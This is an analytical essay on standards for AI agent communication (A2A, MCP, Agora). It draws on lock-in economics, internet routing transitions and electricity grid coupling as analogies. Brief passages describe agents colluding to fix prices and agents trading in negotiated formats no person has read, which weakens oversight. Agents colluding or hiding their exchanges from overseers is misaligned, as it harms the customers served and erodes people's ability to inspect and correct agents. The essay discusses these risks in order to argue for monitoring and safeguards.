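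Four of the same researchers and another Google DeepMind colleague develop the warning in a later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that a network of limited agents might reach general intelligence together, with each supplying skills the others lack. It describes MCP and A2A as critical to this, because agents need some way to find and combine each other's skills. If standards make connecting agents almost free, the agent economy could become complex faster than anyone can build safety measures for it. The expense and difficulty of integration, which A2A's supporters want to remove, would have left more time to build them.

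To slow failures down, they suggest firewalls between different kinds of agents, with requests between groups passing through a monitored and deliberately slow gateway. They also acknowledge what they call the leakage problem. Agents are valuable because they can affect the world, but every channel through which they do so could also allow harm. Requiring human approval at each channel may fail once there are more requests than people can check.

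These two papers rely more on theory and on comparisons with financial markets than on observed failures in agent markets. The comparison fits poorly for a restaurant that orders tomatoes twice a week, because the trading programs of 2010 competed in the same few markets within fractions of a second. It fits better where many agents bid for the same goods or watch the same prices.

The two parts of the case for caution can also lead to different recommendations. Delaying a standard may prevent a premature design, but private protocols could spread during the delay and become just as hard to change. Barriers against contagion don't carry this risk, because companies can build them around a protocol they already share. If the case for caution is right, known flaws in the first versions will persist for many years, and failures will spread between companies that have little in common except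 their connections.

### The case that formats matter little

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different approach a month before Anthropic released MCP. Its protocol, Agora, lets agents work out their own message formats. Agora responds to a trade-off between versatility (handling any subject), efficiency (costing little to run) and portability (taking little human work to support). Plain English can express almost anything, but a language model has to process every message. A fixed data format is cheap to run, but somebody has to write software for it, and it covers only the subjects its designers thought of.

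Agora's agents therefore use existing human-made standards for the most common exchanges, English for rare ones, and formats of their own for those in between. In one demonstration, a London tour company's agent repeatedly asked in English for forecasts from a weather service's agent. The two then negotiated a format in which the tour company's agent would send a place and a date, and the weather agent would return a temperature, the expected rainfall and one of four words for the conditions. Each agent wrote a small program for its side, and after that neither needed a language model to exchange a forecast.

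The agents record such an agreement in a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything another agent needs to use the format. They identify the document by its hash, a short string calculated from the text. Any change to the text produces a different hash, so two agents can confirm they are using the same document without a central body to assign names. Each message contains the hash, the content and at least one place where a newcomer can download the document. An agent that has never dealt with the weather service can therefore adopt the format without negotiating.

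Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, compared with an average of $0.020 for each exchange in English, so the agents recovered the expense by the third forecast. Marro and colleagues then built a network of 100 agents that used three different language models. In this network, 85 agents were assistants with requests to fulfil and 15 provided services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food. Handling 1,000 requests cost $36.23 when the agents used only English and $7.67 with Agora, a saving of 79%. Some requests set off chains of actions that no single agent had planned in full. For example, a restaurant's agent called a delivery service's agent, which checked with a traffic agent before sending a driver.

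This is good evidence that agents can settle on formats without human help, even with 2024's models, which were much weaker than today's. It doesn't show whether agents with no prior connection could do the same, because the researchers gave the agents each other's addresses and set up the links by hand. One team also ran the whole network, so no agent had to decide whether a partner was honest. Agora makes the shared standard much smaller but still needs one, since every agent has to understand the hash and know where to look for the document.

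Later papers also discuss Agora. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares it with MCP, A2A and the Agent Network Protocol, and *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) emphasises how Agora's agents move gradually from open conversation to fixed formats. These papers don't show that companies use Agora. Its more important successor is a broader argument about translation, which would apply even if nobody adopted Agora.

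Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, expect AI to make almost any two digital services compatible. An agent can read the descriptions of two data formats and write code to convert one into the other. Where a service offers no interface for programs, an agent can use its website by clicking buttons and filling in forms. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, agents' best success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. If a few prompts can replace weeks of engineering, a company gains little from keeping its format private. Marro and Torr also recommend adapters between A2A, MCP and future protocols, so that users can switch if the field fragments.

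They don't expect lock-in to disappear, though, because it may move from the data format to the agent. A company whose agent serves millions of people can bargain with the services that want to reach those people, and may favour the services that pay. A restaurant could then change its message format in an afternoon and still depend on one firm's agent to choose its suppliers.

Tomašev and colleagues, writing on agent economies, call common protocols necessary but insufficient, because large markets also need reliable authentication and billing built on a secure identity system. Moure and colleagues observe that a protocol is only as useful as the data it can reach. Branscombe's point about directories also applies. Whoever controls the supplier's agent's identity checks, search listing and login has more influence over the tomato order than whoever designed the message.

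A translator can change the form of information but can't supply information that the sender left out. If A2A doesn't require the supplier to disclose a surcharge for urgent orders, and the supplier omits it, no translator can recover it from the quote. Agora's agents could negotiate a format with a field for the surcharge, but only if the supplier agreed. So what a standard requires matters even when its format is easy to convert. Translators also make mistakes. Marro and Torr warn that agents may match the wrong fields or drop important ones without anyone noticing, so an order for forty kilos could arrive as an order for forty boxes.

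If formats matter little, companies will change them often and easily, and several will remain in use without much harm. The serious disputes will then be about directories, logins and platforms' terms of service.

### Positions that combine

Few of these authors are wholly on one side. Tomašev and colleagues want barriers around agent markets, but they also recommend open, universal standards because they fear closed platforms whose agents can't work with anyone else's. The two recommendations are compatible because agents can share a standard for exchanging messages while barriers limit which messages get through and how fast. DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* even suggests that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because outsiders can watch and restrict what passes between agents more easily than they can interpret one system's reasoning.

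Morabito and Tatipamula also want standards early. They would standardise the parts that are likely to last, such as a way to verify an agent's identity, and leave models and tools free to change. It is hard to know in advance which parts will last. Marro and Torr urge researchers to join standards groups, since agents still need common ways to find each other and delegate tasks securely.

The remaining disagreement is largely about what to do first. Someone who thinks private platforms are about to become closed would finish the common standard now and repair it later. Someone who doubts that repairs are possible would spend longer on the design. Someone who trusts translators to connect different formats would leave the formats alone and work on access. Who is right depends on facts that none of these works establishes.

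### What the disagreement depends on

The case for caution depends most on how long early choices survive after something better becomes available. A mistake in A2A is only a nuisance if companies can agree on a replacement and move to it within a year or two, but if they usually can't, Chan's advice to monitor for now becomes risky.

Gateways that translate between protocols could make it less important whether early protocols persist, but they have to preserve more than the contents of an order. A digital signature, for instance, covers the exact data the sender signed. If a gateway rewrites the message, the signature is no longer valid, and the supplier has to trust the gateway instead. Gateways that carry orders but lose proof of who sent them would support Marro and Torr's view on compatibility but leave the problem of accountability unsolved.

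A standard or a translator doesn't help an agent that a company refuses to serve. Moure and colleagues mention that Anthropic temporarily cut off a coding application's direct access to its Claude models when OpenAI, a competitor, was about to buy the application's maker. If refusals like this are common, they weaken the case for an early standard the most.

Supporters also hope that shared infrastructure will make conflict between agents less likely. Chan and colleagues note that even rational parties may fail to cooperate if they can't make credible promises. Commitment devices, such as deposits or contracts that penalize or prevent breaking a promise, could help, but only if agents can use them competently and their owners can't easily get around them.

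Better cooperation may also harm people outside the agreement. Agents collude when they coordinate to benefit themselves or their owners at the expense of outsiders or the people they serve. Two suppliers' agents could use the same channel to share a delivery lorry or to fix the price of tomatoes. Collusion may not even need a channel: *Distributional AGI Safety* cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating directly. If language-model agents do the same, a stricter protocol would prevent only the collusion that relies on direct communication.

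Early protocols may also affect oversight capacity, which is people's ability to find out what agents did, attribute it to someone, and stop or reverse it. Common identifiers and records should increase this capacity, but a large enough volume of transactions could overwhelm the people who read the records. Formats that agents negotiate themselves can also make oversight harder, because two agents may trade for months in a format no person has looked at. Agora's protocol documents are in plain text, so an inspector could read one if the agents kept a copy and their owners handed it over.

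## Do early standards persist?

When two standards compete and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, chance can determine which one survives. The best-known economic model of this process is in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the arithmetic.

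### How a lead becomes permanent

Suppose that firms are choosing between two agent protocols, A and B. Half of the firms prefer A for reasons of their own, perhaps because it suits their software, and half prefer B. They choose one at a time, in random order, and each firm keeps what it chose. A firm gains r for every firm already using the protocol it picks, and it values its own favourite at d more than the other. For a firm that prefers A, the advantage of choosing A is therefore:

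d + r × (A's users − B's users)

This becomes negative once B leads by more than d/r users. If d is 2 and r is 0.1, the critical lead is 20.

Until one protocol leads by more than 20 users, every firm chooses the one it prefers, so the lead rises and falls at random, like the score in a series of coin tosses. Chance eventually pushes the lead past 20, which takes about 440 choices on average with these numbers. Firms that prefer the other protocol then choose the leader too, which widens the lead, so the other protocol never gains another user.

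Arthur concluded that someone who knew every firm's preferences still couldn't predict the winning protocol, because the outcome would depend on which firms happened to choose early. The winner might also be the worse protocol in the long run. Once one protocol was far enough ahead, small subsidies would no longer help the other. Suppose protocol A has 50 more users than protocol B. A firm that prefers B gives up 2 by choosing A but gains 5 from A's extra users, so a government would have to pay it more than 3 to choose B, and the required payment would rise with each new user of A. Arthur warned that a subsidy large enough to work could tip the whole market to B instead of restoring a balance.

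The basic model assumes that firms can't wait, that they ignore what others may choose later, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. If firms do consider what others will choose, lock-in can become more likely, because they may join whichever protocol they think will win. However, the benefit of extra users may level off, and Arthur noted that two technologies can then share a market. The benefit seems likely to level off for many agents. For example, a restaurant whose agent can already reach sixty tomato suppliers gains almost nothing from reaching one more.

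### What a gateway does to the arithmetic

Arthur's model has no gateways, but we can add one as an illustration. Suppose a translator gives a firm a share g of the benefit it would get from users of the other protocol if they used the same protocol as the firm. Each user of A is then worth r to a firm that chooses A and gr to a firm that chooses B. The difference falls to r(1 − g), so the critical lead rises to d/(r(1 − g)).

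| Share of the benefit the gateway delivers | Critical lead | Average number of choices before one protocol passes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | About 440 |
| 50% | 40 | About 1,700 |
| 90% | 200 | About 40,000 |
| 99% | 2,000 | About 4 million |

With a good gateway, lock-in could take so long that a market of a few thousand firms would probably never reach it. A gateway also helps a firm leave a protocol that has already become dominant. Suppose a firm shares the old protocol with 100 others and values a new one at 2 more. If it moves alone without a gateway, it gains 2 but loses the benefit of sharing a protocol, which is worth 10. With a gateway that preserves 90% of that benefit, it loses only 1, so moving is worthwhile if the new software costs less than the net gain of 1. Electricity companies once benefited in a similar way from the rotary converter, which linked alternating-current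 and direct-current systems.

If language models can write translators for almost nothing, as Marro and Torr expect, early protocols should be much easier to replace than Arthur's original model implies. But the illustration assumes that a gateway delivers the same share of every kind of exchange, which is unlikely. A request for a price might lose nothing in translation, but a large order also needs proof of who placed it and that they had permission, which a gateway might not preserve.

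If the gateway logs in to the supplier with the restaurant's own credential, it can do anything the restaurant can do, and the supplier's records will attribute its actions to the restaurant. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of MCP servers, describes this problem in servers that pass a caller's credential on to another service. If the gateway uses its own credential instead, the supplier knows only that the gateway placed an order.

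Permissions are hard to translate when one protocol has no equivalent for them. If the restaurant's protocol lacks A2A's "authorisation required" pause, the gateway has to report the pause as a failure or approve the step itself. Meaning can change even when every field has a counterpart. In one protocol, "confirmed" might mean that the supplier has booked a lorry, while in the other it might mean only that the supplier has received the order.

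A gateway might therefore provide 95% of the benefit for quotes but almost none for orders that need a signed approval. Firms could switch protocols freely for casual enquiries but stay locked into the old one for business where accountability matters most.

### When persistence does harm

A standard can last for centuries without making anyone worse off. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence's cathedral whose hand turned anticlockwise. Such clocks disappeared after about 1550, leaving clockwise as the standard, and it is hard to see what anyone lost. Persistence does harm only if users would have gained more from an alternative than it would have cost them to switch.

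The standard example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the early 1870s to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming, and Remington put the machine into mass production. Employers bought the keyboard that most typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. The layout stayed after better machines had solved the jamming problem. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

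Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments had poor controls and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. In a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra training. Later ergonomic research found little or no advantage for Dvorak's layout. The ten-day figure is also hard to reconcile with how employers behaved. A company with a hundred typists could have retrained them all and kept the profit, whatever keyboards other companies used.

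Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger argument about harm. They don't refute Arthur's mathematics, and QWERTY certainly persisted, but the most famous example of a bad standard surviving may have been an adequate one. Critics of A2A would likewise have to name a better design that was worth switching to.

Users may fail to switch to a better design even when they all want it. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, shows that this can happen when firms are unsure what the others want. If every firm knows that all the others want to switch, they all do. The last firm will follow once the rest have moved, so the firm before it can safely move, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

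Suppose two firms each earn 10 with an old protocol and would each earn 12 if both used a new one, but a firm that moved alone would earn 6. Going first is worthwhile only if the chance that the other firm follows is more than two in three. The firms may therefore wait for each other indefinitely, even though both want the new protocol. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. In their model, firms that all want the change can end the stalemate by telling each other so. But when one firm would lose from the switch, talking can make it less likely, even if the other firm would gain more.

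A2A's steering committee lets eight large companies discuss their plans with each other. It is less useful to the thousands of other firms that might use the protocol, because they have to guess what their partners will do.

### Two changes to the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the information on. The original protocol had no way to check whether a network was entitled to announce a block. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block.

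On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced a route for 256 of YouTube's addresses, after Pakistan's government ordered providers to block the site. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* explains that routers preferred this route because it was more specific than YouTube's, which covered a block of 1,024 addresses that included those 256. PCCW Global, one of Pakistan Telecom's providers, forwarded the announcement to the rest of the internet. Refice's *YouTube (Prefix) Hijacking* dates the outage from 18:47 to 21:03 UTC.

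PCCW Global could have prevented this without any change to BGP. CircleID, an internet industry site, pointed out afterwards that a provider can limit which announcements it accepts from a customer. The weakness was that every other network depended on PCCW Global to set such limits.

Engineers kept BGP and built a separate system of signed records beside it. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a record of which network may announce it, and other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that these records first covered a majority of routes under IPv4, the older and still widely used address system, on 1 May 2024. That was more than sixteen years after the YouTube outage. By about mid-2026, Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* put the share at two-thirds. Routers accept the remaining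 routes without this check.

Networks have also been quicker to publish records than to check them. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) attributes the gap to risk, since publishing a record is easy and safe, but a network that starts rejecting announcements may cut off legitimate traffic by mistake. The records also identify only the network where a route should start, so they can't expose a false path to it. Newer records address this by naming each network's providers, but only about 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026, according to an APNIC review (2026).

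Adoption can be much faster. Kentik, a network monitoring company, reports that Chinese networks published records for the vast majority of their routes within weeks. This suggests that the long delay elsewhere came more from incentives and coordination than from technology.

The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network and a forerunner of the internet, replaced its main protocol outright. Its computers used the Network Control Program (NCP), which served a single network and was unsuitable for joining many. Jon Postel's *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (1981) gave them until 1 January 1983 to move to TCP/IP, the protocols that the internet still uses. During 1982, computers that ran both protocols relayed mail, files and logins between those that ran only NCP and those that ran only TCP/IP. The operators also switched NCP off for a day in the middle of the year and two days in the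 autumn to warn sites that hadn't started. Some sites still missed the deadline and took several more months to switch.

When the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983, it had only a few hundred computers, and the US Department of Defense, which funded it, could disable the old protocol. Nobody has had that power over the internet since. Engineers published IPv6, the replacement for IPv4, in the 1990s, but much of the internet still relies on IPv4.

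Neither case matches agent protocols closely. A network that stopped using BGP would lose its connection to the rest of the internet, whereas a supplier's agent can support two protocols at once. Unlike the ARPANET's operators, A2A's committee can't switch off an old version on other companies' servers.

The public part of A2A, however, is closer in size to the ARPANET of 1983 than to today's internet. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid public Agent Cards. They checked the cards against version 1.0, so they may have missed agents still on 0.3, and they couldn't see agents inside companies. But their count is similar to the 258 conforming providers in APIs.io's directory. If the public network is this small, replacing a bad design would be far easier now than after a few years of growth.

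### How much agent protocols have changed

A2A 1.0 renamed the commands that agents send each other, changed how messages label their contents, and moved the agent's address to a different part of its card. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, tested every pairing of old and new software. Here are its results in terms of the tomato order.

| | Supplier on 0.3 | Supplier on 1.0, compatibility mode off | Supplier on 1.0, compatibility mode on |
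|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant on 0.3 | Works | Fails | Works |
| Restaurant on 1.0 | Works | Works | Works |

In the pairing that fails, the restaurant's agent fetches the card, can't find the address where it expects it, and stops before sending an order. The compatibility mode is off by default, so a supplier that upgrades without reading the instructions will shut out customers that haven't upgraded. The test used an agent that only returns a greeting, so it shows that basic messages get through, but not whether signatures, pauses for approval or extensions work.

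New versions also take time to reach developers. Ghumare notes that the official JavaScript kit did not fully support version 1.0 until July 22, 2026, four months after the freeze, and advises developers to plan for such gaps because the project's six language kits aren't updated at the same time. MuleSoft took about five months. Firms could upgrade from these dates, but many will have done so later or not yet.

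The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has changed at least as much, with far more users. In March 2025, the project replaced its method of carrying messages to remote servers and added batching, which lets a program send several requests together. It removed batching three months later (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In July 2026, it dropped the opening exchange and the sessions that every connection had depended on. Willison (2026) calls this the most significant change since MCP's launch.

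By then, developers were downloading MCP's main kits close to half a billion times a month, according to *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). This heavy use did not stop the maintainers from removing a central part of the design. As with A2A, though, one project controlled both the old version and the new one.

There is some evidence that users can leave MCP. Willison, a software developer, writes that interest in MCP faded towards the end of 2025, when people noticed that an agent with access to a command line could do most of what it did, and more flexibly. This is one developer's impression, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads rose fourfold in the first seven months of 2026. Still, a command line can reach a service without any agent protocol, so it gives users a way to leave that Arthur's firms didn't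 have. Willison has since returned to MCP, partly because its tools are easier to audit and control.

IBM's merger of its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A is the closest case so far of one agent protocol displacing another. The protocol was only about five months old, so few firms had much to lose, and IBM kept some influence over the result through its seat on A2A's committee. The merger shows that a sponsor will sometimes give up a young protocol, but it is poor evidence of what would happen if thousands of firms had built their ordering systems on that protocol.

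MCP's history with logins looks more like BGP's with route checking. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports that the first version, from November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, because MCP began as a way to connect programs on the same computer. The maintainers added an OAuth login system within five months, but many operators haven't adopted it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 public MCP servers, most of which lacked OAuth credentials.

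Some of those servers, such as a public weather service, may not need a login because they have little to protect. Kraishan's census, which examined source code instead of probing running servers, gives a much lower figure for dangerous cases. It flagged 9.6% of 14,353 servers for accepting network connections without authentication. A manual check of a sample suggested that about seven in ten of the flags were correct, which leaves roughly 7%, or about a thousand servers.

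Extensions let firms add a missing safeguard without waiting for a new version of a protocol. A2A has four official extensions, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). One of them, Traceability, labels related requests so that investigators can follow a job from agent to agent, but it doesn't provide records protected against tampering. *Anumati* (2026) describes a consent system that works with both A2A and MCP without changing the core of either. Each participating agent needs only an extra software library.

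But the other agent needs the library too. Two firms could agree to disclose surcharges for urgent orders and have an extension running within days, but most of the market could go without it for years, as many networks went without route records. Firms could speed up adoption by refusing partners that lack the extension, but this could split agents into groups that can't trade with each other.

The maintainers of A2A and MCP can still rewrite their specifications easily, but they have much less control over what operators run. They are also starting to make changes more slowly. In a talk at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe, two A2A maintainers described the breaking changes in version 1.0 as unavoidable on the way to a durable standard. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP had no formal policy until July 2026 for removing features, and now gives users at least twelve months' notice. *A More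 Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced that new versions will normally appear every March and September, with no new features added in the two and a half months before each release.

Suppose a serious failure in August 2027 shows that one of MCP's features is unsafe. The Core Maintainers could vote to include a critical security fix in the September release. A redesigned feature would have to wait until March 2028, unless they published it as an extension. If they deprecated the old feature in the March release, it would stay in the specification until at least March 2029, about nineteen months after the failure. Judging by the response to MCP's login rules, many servers would keep using it after that.

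## What electricity grids show about joining and separating networks

Electricity companies have had to work with old standards for more than a century and have found several ways to connect systems that don't match. They have also had to decide how tightly to join systems that do match, which no standard determines. The owners of agents face both problems, because a protocol that carries a restaurant's order to a supplier can carry a mistake just as easily.

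### Frequency, synchronisation and DC ties

A battery produces direct current (DC), which flows one way. Most power stations produce alternating current (AC), which flows back and forth. Its frequency is the number of complete cycles per second, measured in hertz. North America uses 60 hertz and Europe uses 50. AC became the norm largely because a simple device, the transformer, can raise its voltage for long-distance transmission, which reduces losses, and lower it again for use in homes. The US Department of Energy notes that the voltage of DC is harder to change.

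In a conventional power station, a turbine spins a generator, and the generator's speed sets the frequency. Generators on the same AC grid have to turn in step, like the pedals of a tandem bicycle. If one large station fails, demand stays the same, so the remaining generators have to carry more load and slow down slightly. The frequency falls across the whole grid, and automatic speed controls called governors let more steam or water into the turbines. A station a thousand miles away starts supplying more power within seconds, without anyone requesting it.

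A synchronous connection joins two AC grids so that they share one frequency. If a power station fails in one grid, extra power flows in from the other, in an amount the operators don't choose. This is very useful if the connecting lines can carry the extra power. If they can't, protective switches disconnect the overloaded lines and the power shifts to other lines, which may overload too.

A DC tie lets operators choose how much power flows between two grids. One converter turns AC from the first grid into DC, and a second turns the DC back into AC in step with the second grid. Direct current has no frequency, so the two grids' frequencies don't have to match. If an operator sets the tie to carry 200 megawatts, enough for about 160,000 average American homes, it will keep carrying that amount when one grid slows down, unless engineers have programmed it to respond. *Boosting reliability*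 (Levine and Zhang, 2026) describes "back-to-back" ties, which have both converters on one site. These ties are expensive, and in an emergency they can't deliver more than their capacity.

Two grids can share a standard frequency without being synchronised. The grids that serve New York and Los Angeles are compatible but only loosely coupled. A toaster from New York works in Los Angeles because both cities use 60 hertz, but no AC line joins the two grids, so one may be running very slightly faster than the other.

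### The rotary converter

Schenectady History, a local history site, describes the 1880s as a stalemate between DC and AC. Thomas Edison's companies sold DC, which ran motors well and could charge batteries. But at the low voltage customers needed, a DC station could serve only customers within about a mile. AC could travel much further, but at first it had no good motor. By the time it did, many city companies had laid DC cables under the streets, and their customers had bought DC motors. None of this equipment would work on AC.

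Charles Bradley patented a rotary converter in 1888 that combined an AC motor and a DC generator in one machine. It let a company build one large AC station outside the city and send power in at high voltage. A substation could then convert the power to DC for the existing cables, so customers didn't have to change anything.

*L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn 1991, the French version of a 1988 article) argues that this gateway helped AC expand and drive out DC in the United States between 1890 and 1910. A good gateway between two evenly matched standards should help both survive, but AC was better for large stations and long distances, while DC's main advantage in the cities was the equipment already in place. The converter made that equipment usable with AC, so companies could stop building DC stations without abandoning their DC customers.

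Electricity companies paid for the converters and lost some power in each conversion, but they avoided replacing whole networks at once. The makers of DC generating equipment lost the most. The local DC wiring persisted for much longer. Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, cut off its last DC customer in Manhattan in 2007, 125 years after Edison opened his first station there.

Closer coupling helped here because large AC stations produced cheaper power, but it also brought a new risk. Rotary converters turned in step with the AC supply, so a serious disturbance in that supply could stop them. City companies kept large batteries in reserve in case this happened.

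A gateway between A2A and an older agent protocol could have a similar effect. If most new firms preferred A2A, the gateway would let the older protocol's users keep their software. But it would also remove the main reason for anyone else to adopt that protocol, so the protocol's makers might have reason to worry even if their customers welcomed the gateway.

### Japan's two frequencies

In the 1890s, Tokyo's main electricity company bought 50-hertz generators from the German firm AEG, and Osaka's bought 60-hertz generators from General Electric in the United States. The cities were about 400 kilometres apart with no power line between them, so neither company had much reason to consult the other. Neighbouring companies later matched whichever system they wanted to connect to, and the two areas grew until they met in the middle of Japan's main island. Japan still uses mostly 50 hertz in the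 east and 60 hertz in the west (Mitsubishi Electric, 2023).

Neither frequency is clearly better, so the harm comes from having two. In 2012, Japan's economy ministry estimated that unifying them would cost about ¥10 trillion for the electricity companies' equipment alone. At that price, keeping both frequencies and building converters between them may well be the sensible choice, even though nobody starting again would choose two.

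The first converter station opened in 1965 with a capacity of 0.3 gigawatts. By March 2011, three stations could together carry about 1 gigawatt. On 11 March, the Great East Japan Earthquake and tsunami knocked out many of the power stations serving Tokyo and the north-east. Tokyo Electric Power expected demand of 41 gigawatts on 14 March and had 31 available. Even at full capacity, the converters could cover only about a tenth of the gap.

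Hitachi, which makes converters, writes that limited capacity between areas made rolling blackouts unavoidable in parts of the Kanto region, which includes Tokyo. The blackouts continued on and off for two weeks. That summer, the government ordered large users in the affected areas to cut their peak consumption by 15%.

The split's share of the harm is hard to measure. The disaster caused the shortage, and the west could have sent only its spare power, within the limits of the existing lines. If the west could have spared 5 gigawatts, for example, the lack of converters would account for 4 of the missing 10. A common frequency would not have guaranteed enough capacity either. The northern island of Hokkaido uses 50 hertz, as Tokyo does, but in 2011 its only link to the main island was a set of DC cables that could carry 600 megawatts. One benefit of the separation was that the sudden loss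 of eastern power stations couldn't pull down the frequency in Osaka.

Japan responded by building more converters. Capacity between the two areas had reached 1.2 gigawatts by 2013, and a new link raised it to 2.1 gigawatts in 2021, according to Hitachi's technical journal, Hitachi Hyoron. Hitachi is supplying another 600 megawatts at Higashi-Shimizu and Mitsubishi Electric is supplying 300 megawatts at Shin-Sakuma, both due by about the end of March 2028. That will bring the total to 3 gigawatts, 17 years after the earthquake. The grid owners are buying this equipment, and their customers pay for much of it through their bills.

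The gateway therefore worked, but it was far too small when people needed it most. In an ordinary year, a larger converter would have looked like a waste of money.

### One grid from coast to coast

American electricity companies had good reasons to connect their networks. *Making Connections* (LaRiccia, Gramlich and Kaplan, 2026) describes a line proposed in 1931 between New York City, which relied on steam power, and upstate New York, which had hydroelectric stations. The city's demand peaked in December, and upstate output varied with the water supply, so each could help the other. The two companies expected to save $10 million and $4 million on new power stations. In 1904, an engineer from Utah had already predicted that companies could run a string of stations from the Atlantic to the Pacific.

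Connections could also spread failures. On 9 November 1965, a protective relay near Niagara Falls unexpectedly disconnected a line, causing a blackout that affected 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025) reports that engineers and politicians then debated whether to keep connecting power systems. According to *Learning from the Big Blackouts*, in Invention & Technology, New York City's power company had time to disconnect from its neighbours by pressing eight buttons, but its controllers stayed connected and the city lost power. In IEEE Spectrum, Gordon Friedlander (1966) accepted that connections between systems had allowed the failure to spread, but suggested that stronger connections might help prevent another.

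The supporters of connection won. On 7 February 1967, electricity companies and the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs dams, joined the eastern and western grids with AC lines. The combined grid left out Texas and Quebec but held 94% of American generating capacity, according to *Feasibility Assessment of Synchronous Operations* (Overbye, Shetye and colleagues, 2021).

Within months, power was swinging back and forth on the western side, and large unscheduled flows were crossing between the grids. Lines overloaded, and parts of the system broke away. By December 1967, engineers had already had to re-establish the connection. Lloyd, World and Gish (1969) describe the special relay that monitored it from then on. The relay, at a power station in Montana, measured the power flow and how quickly it was changing, and checked for oscillation. When it detected a disturbance developing,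 it separated east from west before the disturbance could spread.

Even with the relay, the companies abandoned the AC links within eight years (Cohn 2020, *Historical Cases for Contemporary Electricity Decisions*). Engineers later compared the arrangement to tying two elephants together with rubber bands. *When the Grid Was the Grid* (Cohn 2019) dates the single grid from 1967 to 1975, but Overbye and colleagues put its end in the early 1970s.

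DC ties replaced the AC connection between the two grids. The first opened in 1977 at Stegall, Nebraska, one of the places where the relay used to cut the AC connection. Seven American ties now join the grids. Their owners include a federal agency, cooperatives and private companies, which mostly built them to serve customers on both sides of the boundary. Caspary, McCalley and colleagues (2015) described the boundary as essentially unchanged since the 1980s.

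The lines may simply have been too weak, so this doesn't prove that close coupling was a mistake. In *Stability Considerations for a Synchronous Interconnection*, Overbye, Shetye and colleagues (2021) joined detailed computer models of the two grids at nine points between Montana and New Mexico, then simulated failures. In one simulation, western stations producing 2,700 megawatts stopped at once. The flow from east to west rose from 150 megawatts to about 2,600, then settled near 2,200. The east supplied most of the missing power because governors respond across the combined grid and the east is about four times as large as the west. The west's frequency recovered better than it would have alone, and the east's fell only slightly.

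A DC tie carrying 150 megawatts would have kept carrying 150 unless someone had programmed it to carry more. The researchers concluded that an AC connection might now be possible with only modest changes to the grid, if the connection had more than a few lines. The 1967 connection had only a few, which was probably a key reason it failed.

Their work also showed that a problem in one part of a joined grid can have effects far away. In one longer simulation, a slow oscillation appeared, and they traced it to a single generator more than a thousand miles from the connection, whose speed control seemed to have the wrong settings.

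The DC ties have been stable but very small. Together they can carry 1,320 megawatts between grids with about 950,000 megawatts of generating capacity (Bloom, Novacheck and colleagues, 2020, *The Value of Increased HVDC Capacity Between Eastern and Western U.S. Grids*). Bloom and colleagues modelled four designs for connecting the grids under eight sets of assumptions about fuel prices, equipment costs and policy. In the best case, the benefits of larger DC links were 2.9 times the costs, though the published version lowered this to 2.5. Most of the gain came from sharing power stations and flexibility across regions.

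Companies have built few larger links despite their apparent high value. Levine and Zhang name cost as the biggest barrier. Part of the reason may be that a tie's owner pays for the converters while companies and customers far away share the benefits. Cohn also stresses that no single authority runs the American power system, so a large project needs support from many organisations with different goals.

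The federal government is now trying to add transmission capacity between the eastern and western grids. In November 2026, it offered up to $2.8 billion in conditional financing for a 106-mile DC link in Wyoming (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers $2.8B Conditional Loan for 1.8-GW Wyoming Link*). The link would carry more than the seven existing ties combined. Federally funded projects could together increase east-west capacity by 440%, according to Howland (2026, *DOE-funded transmission projects could boost East-West transfer capacity 440%*).

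### How far the comparison goes

The American case is the clearest evidence that compatibility and coupling are separate choices. The two grids used 60 hertz before they were joined in 1967, while they were joined, and after they separated. Likewise, two groups of agents could share A2A and still limit what passes between them.

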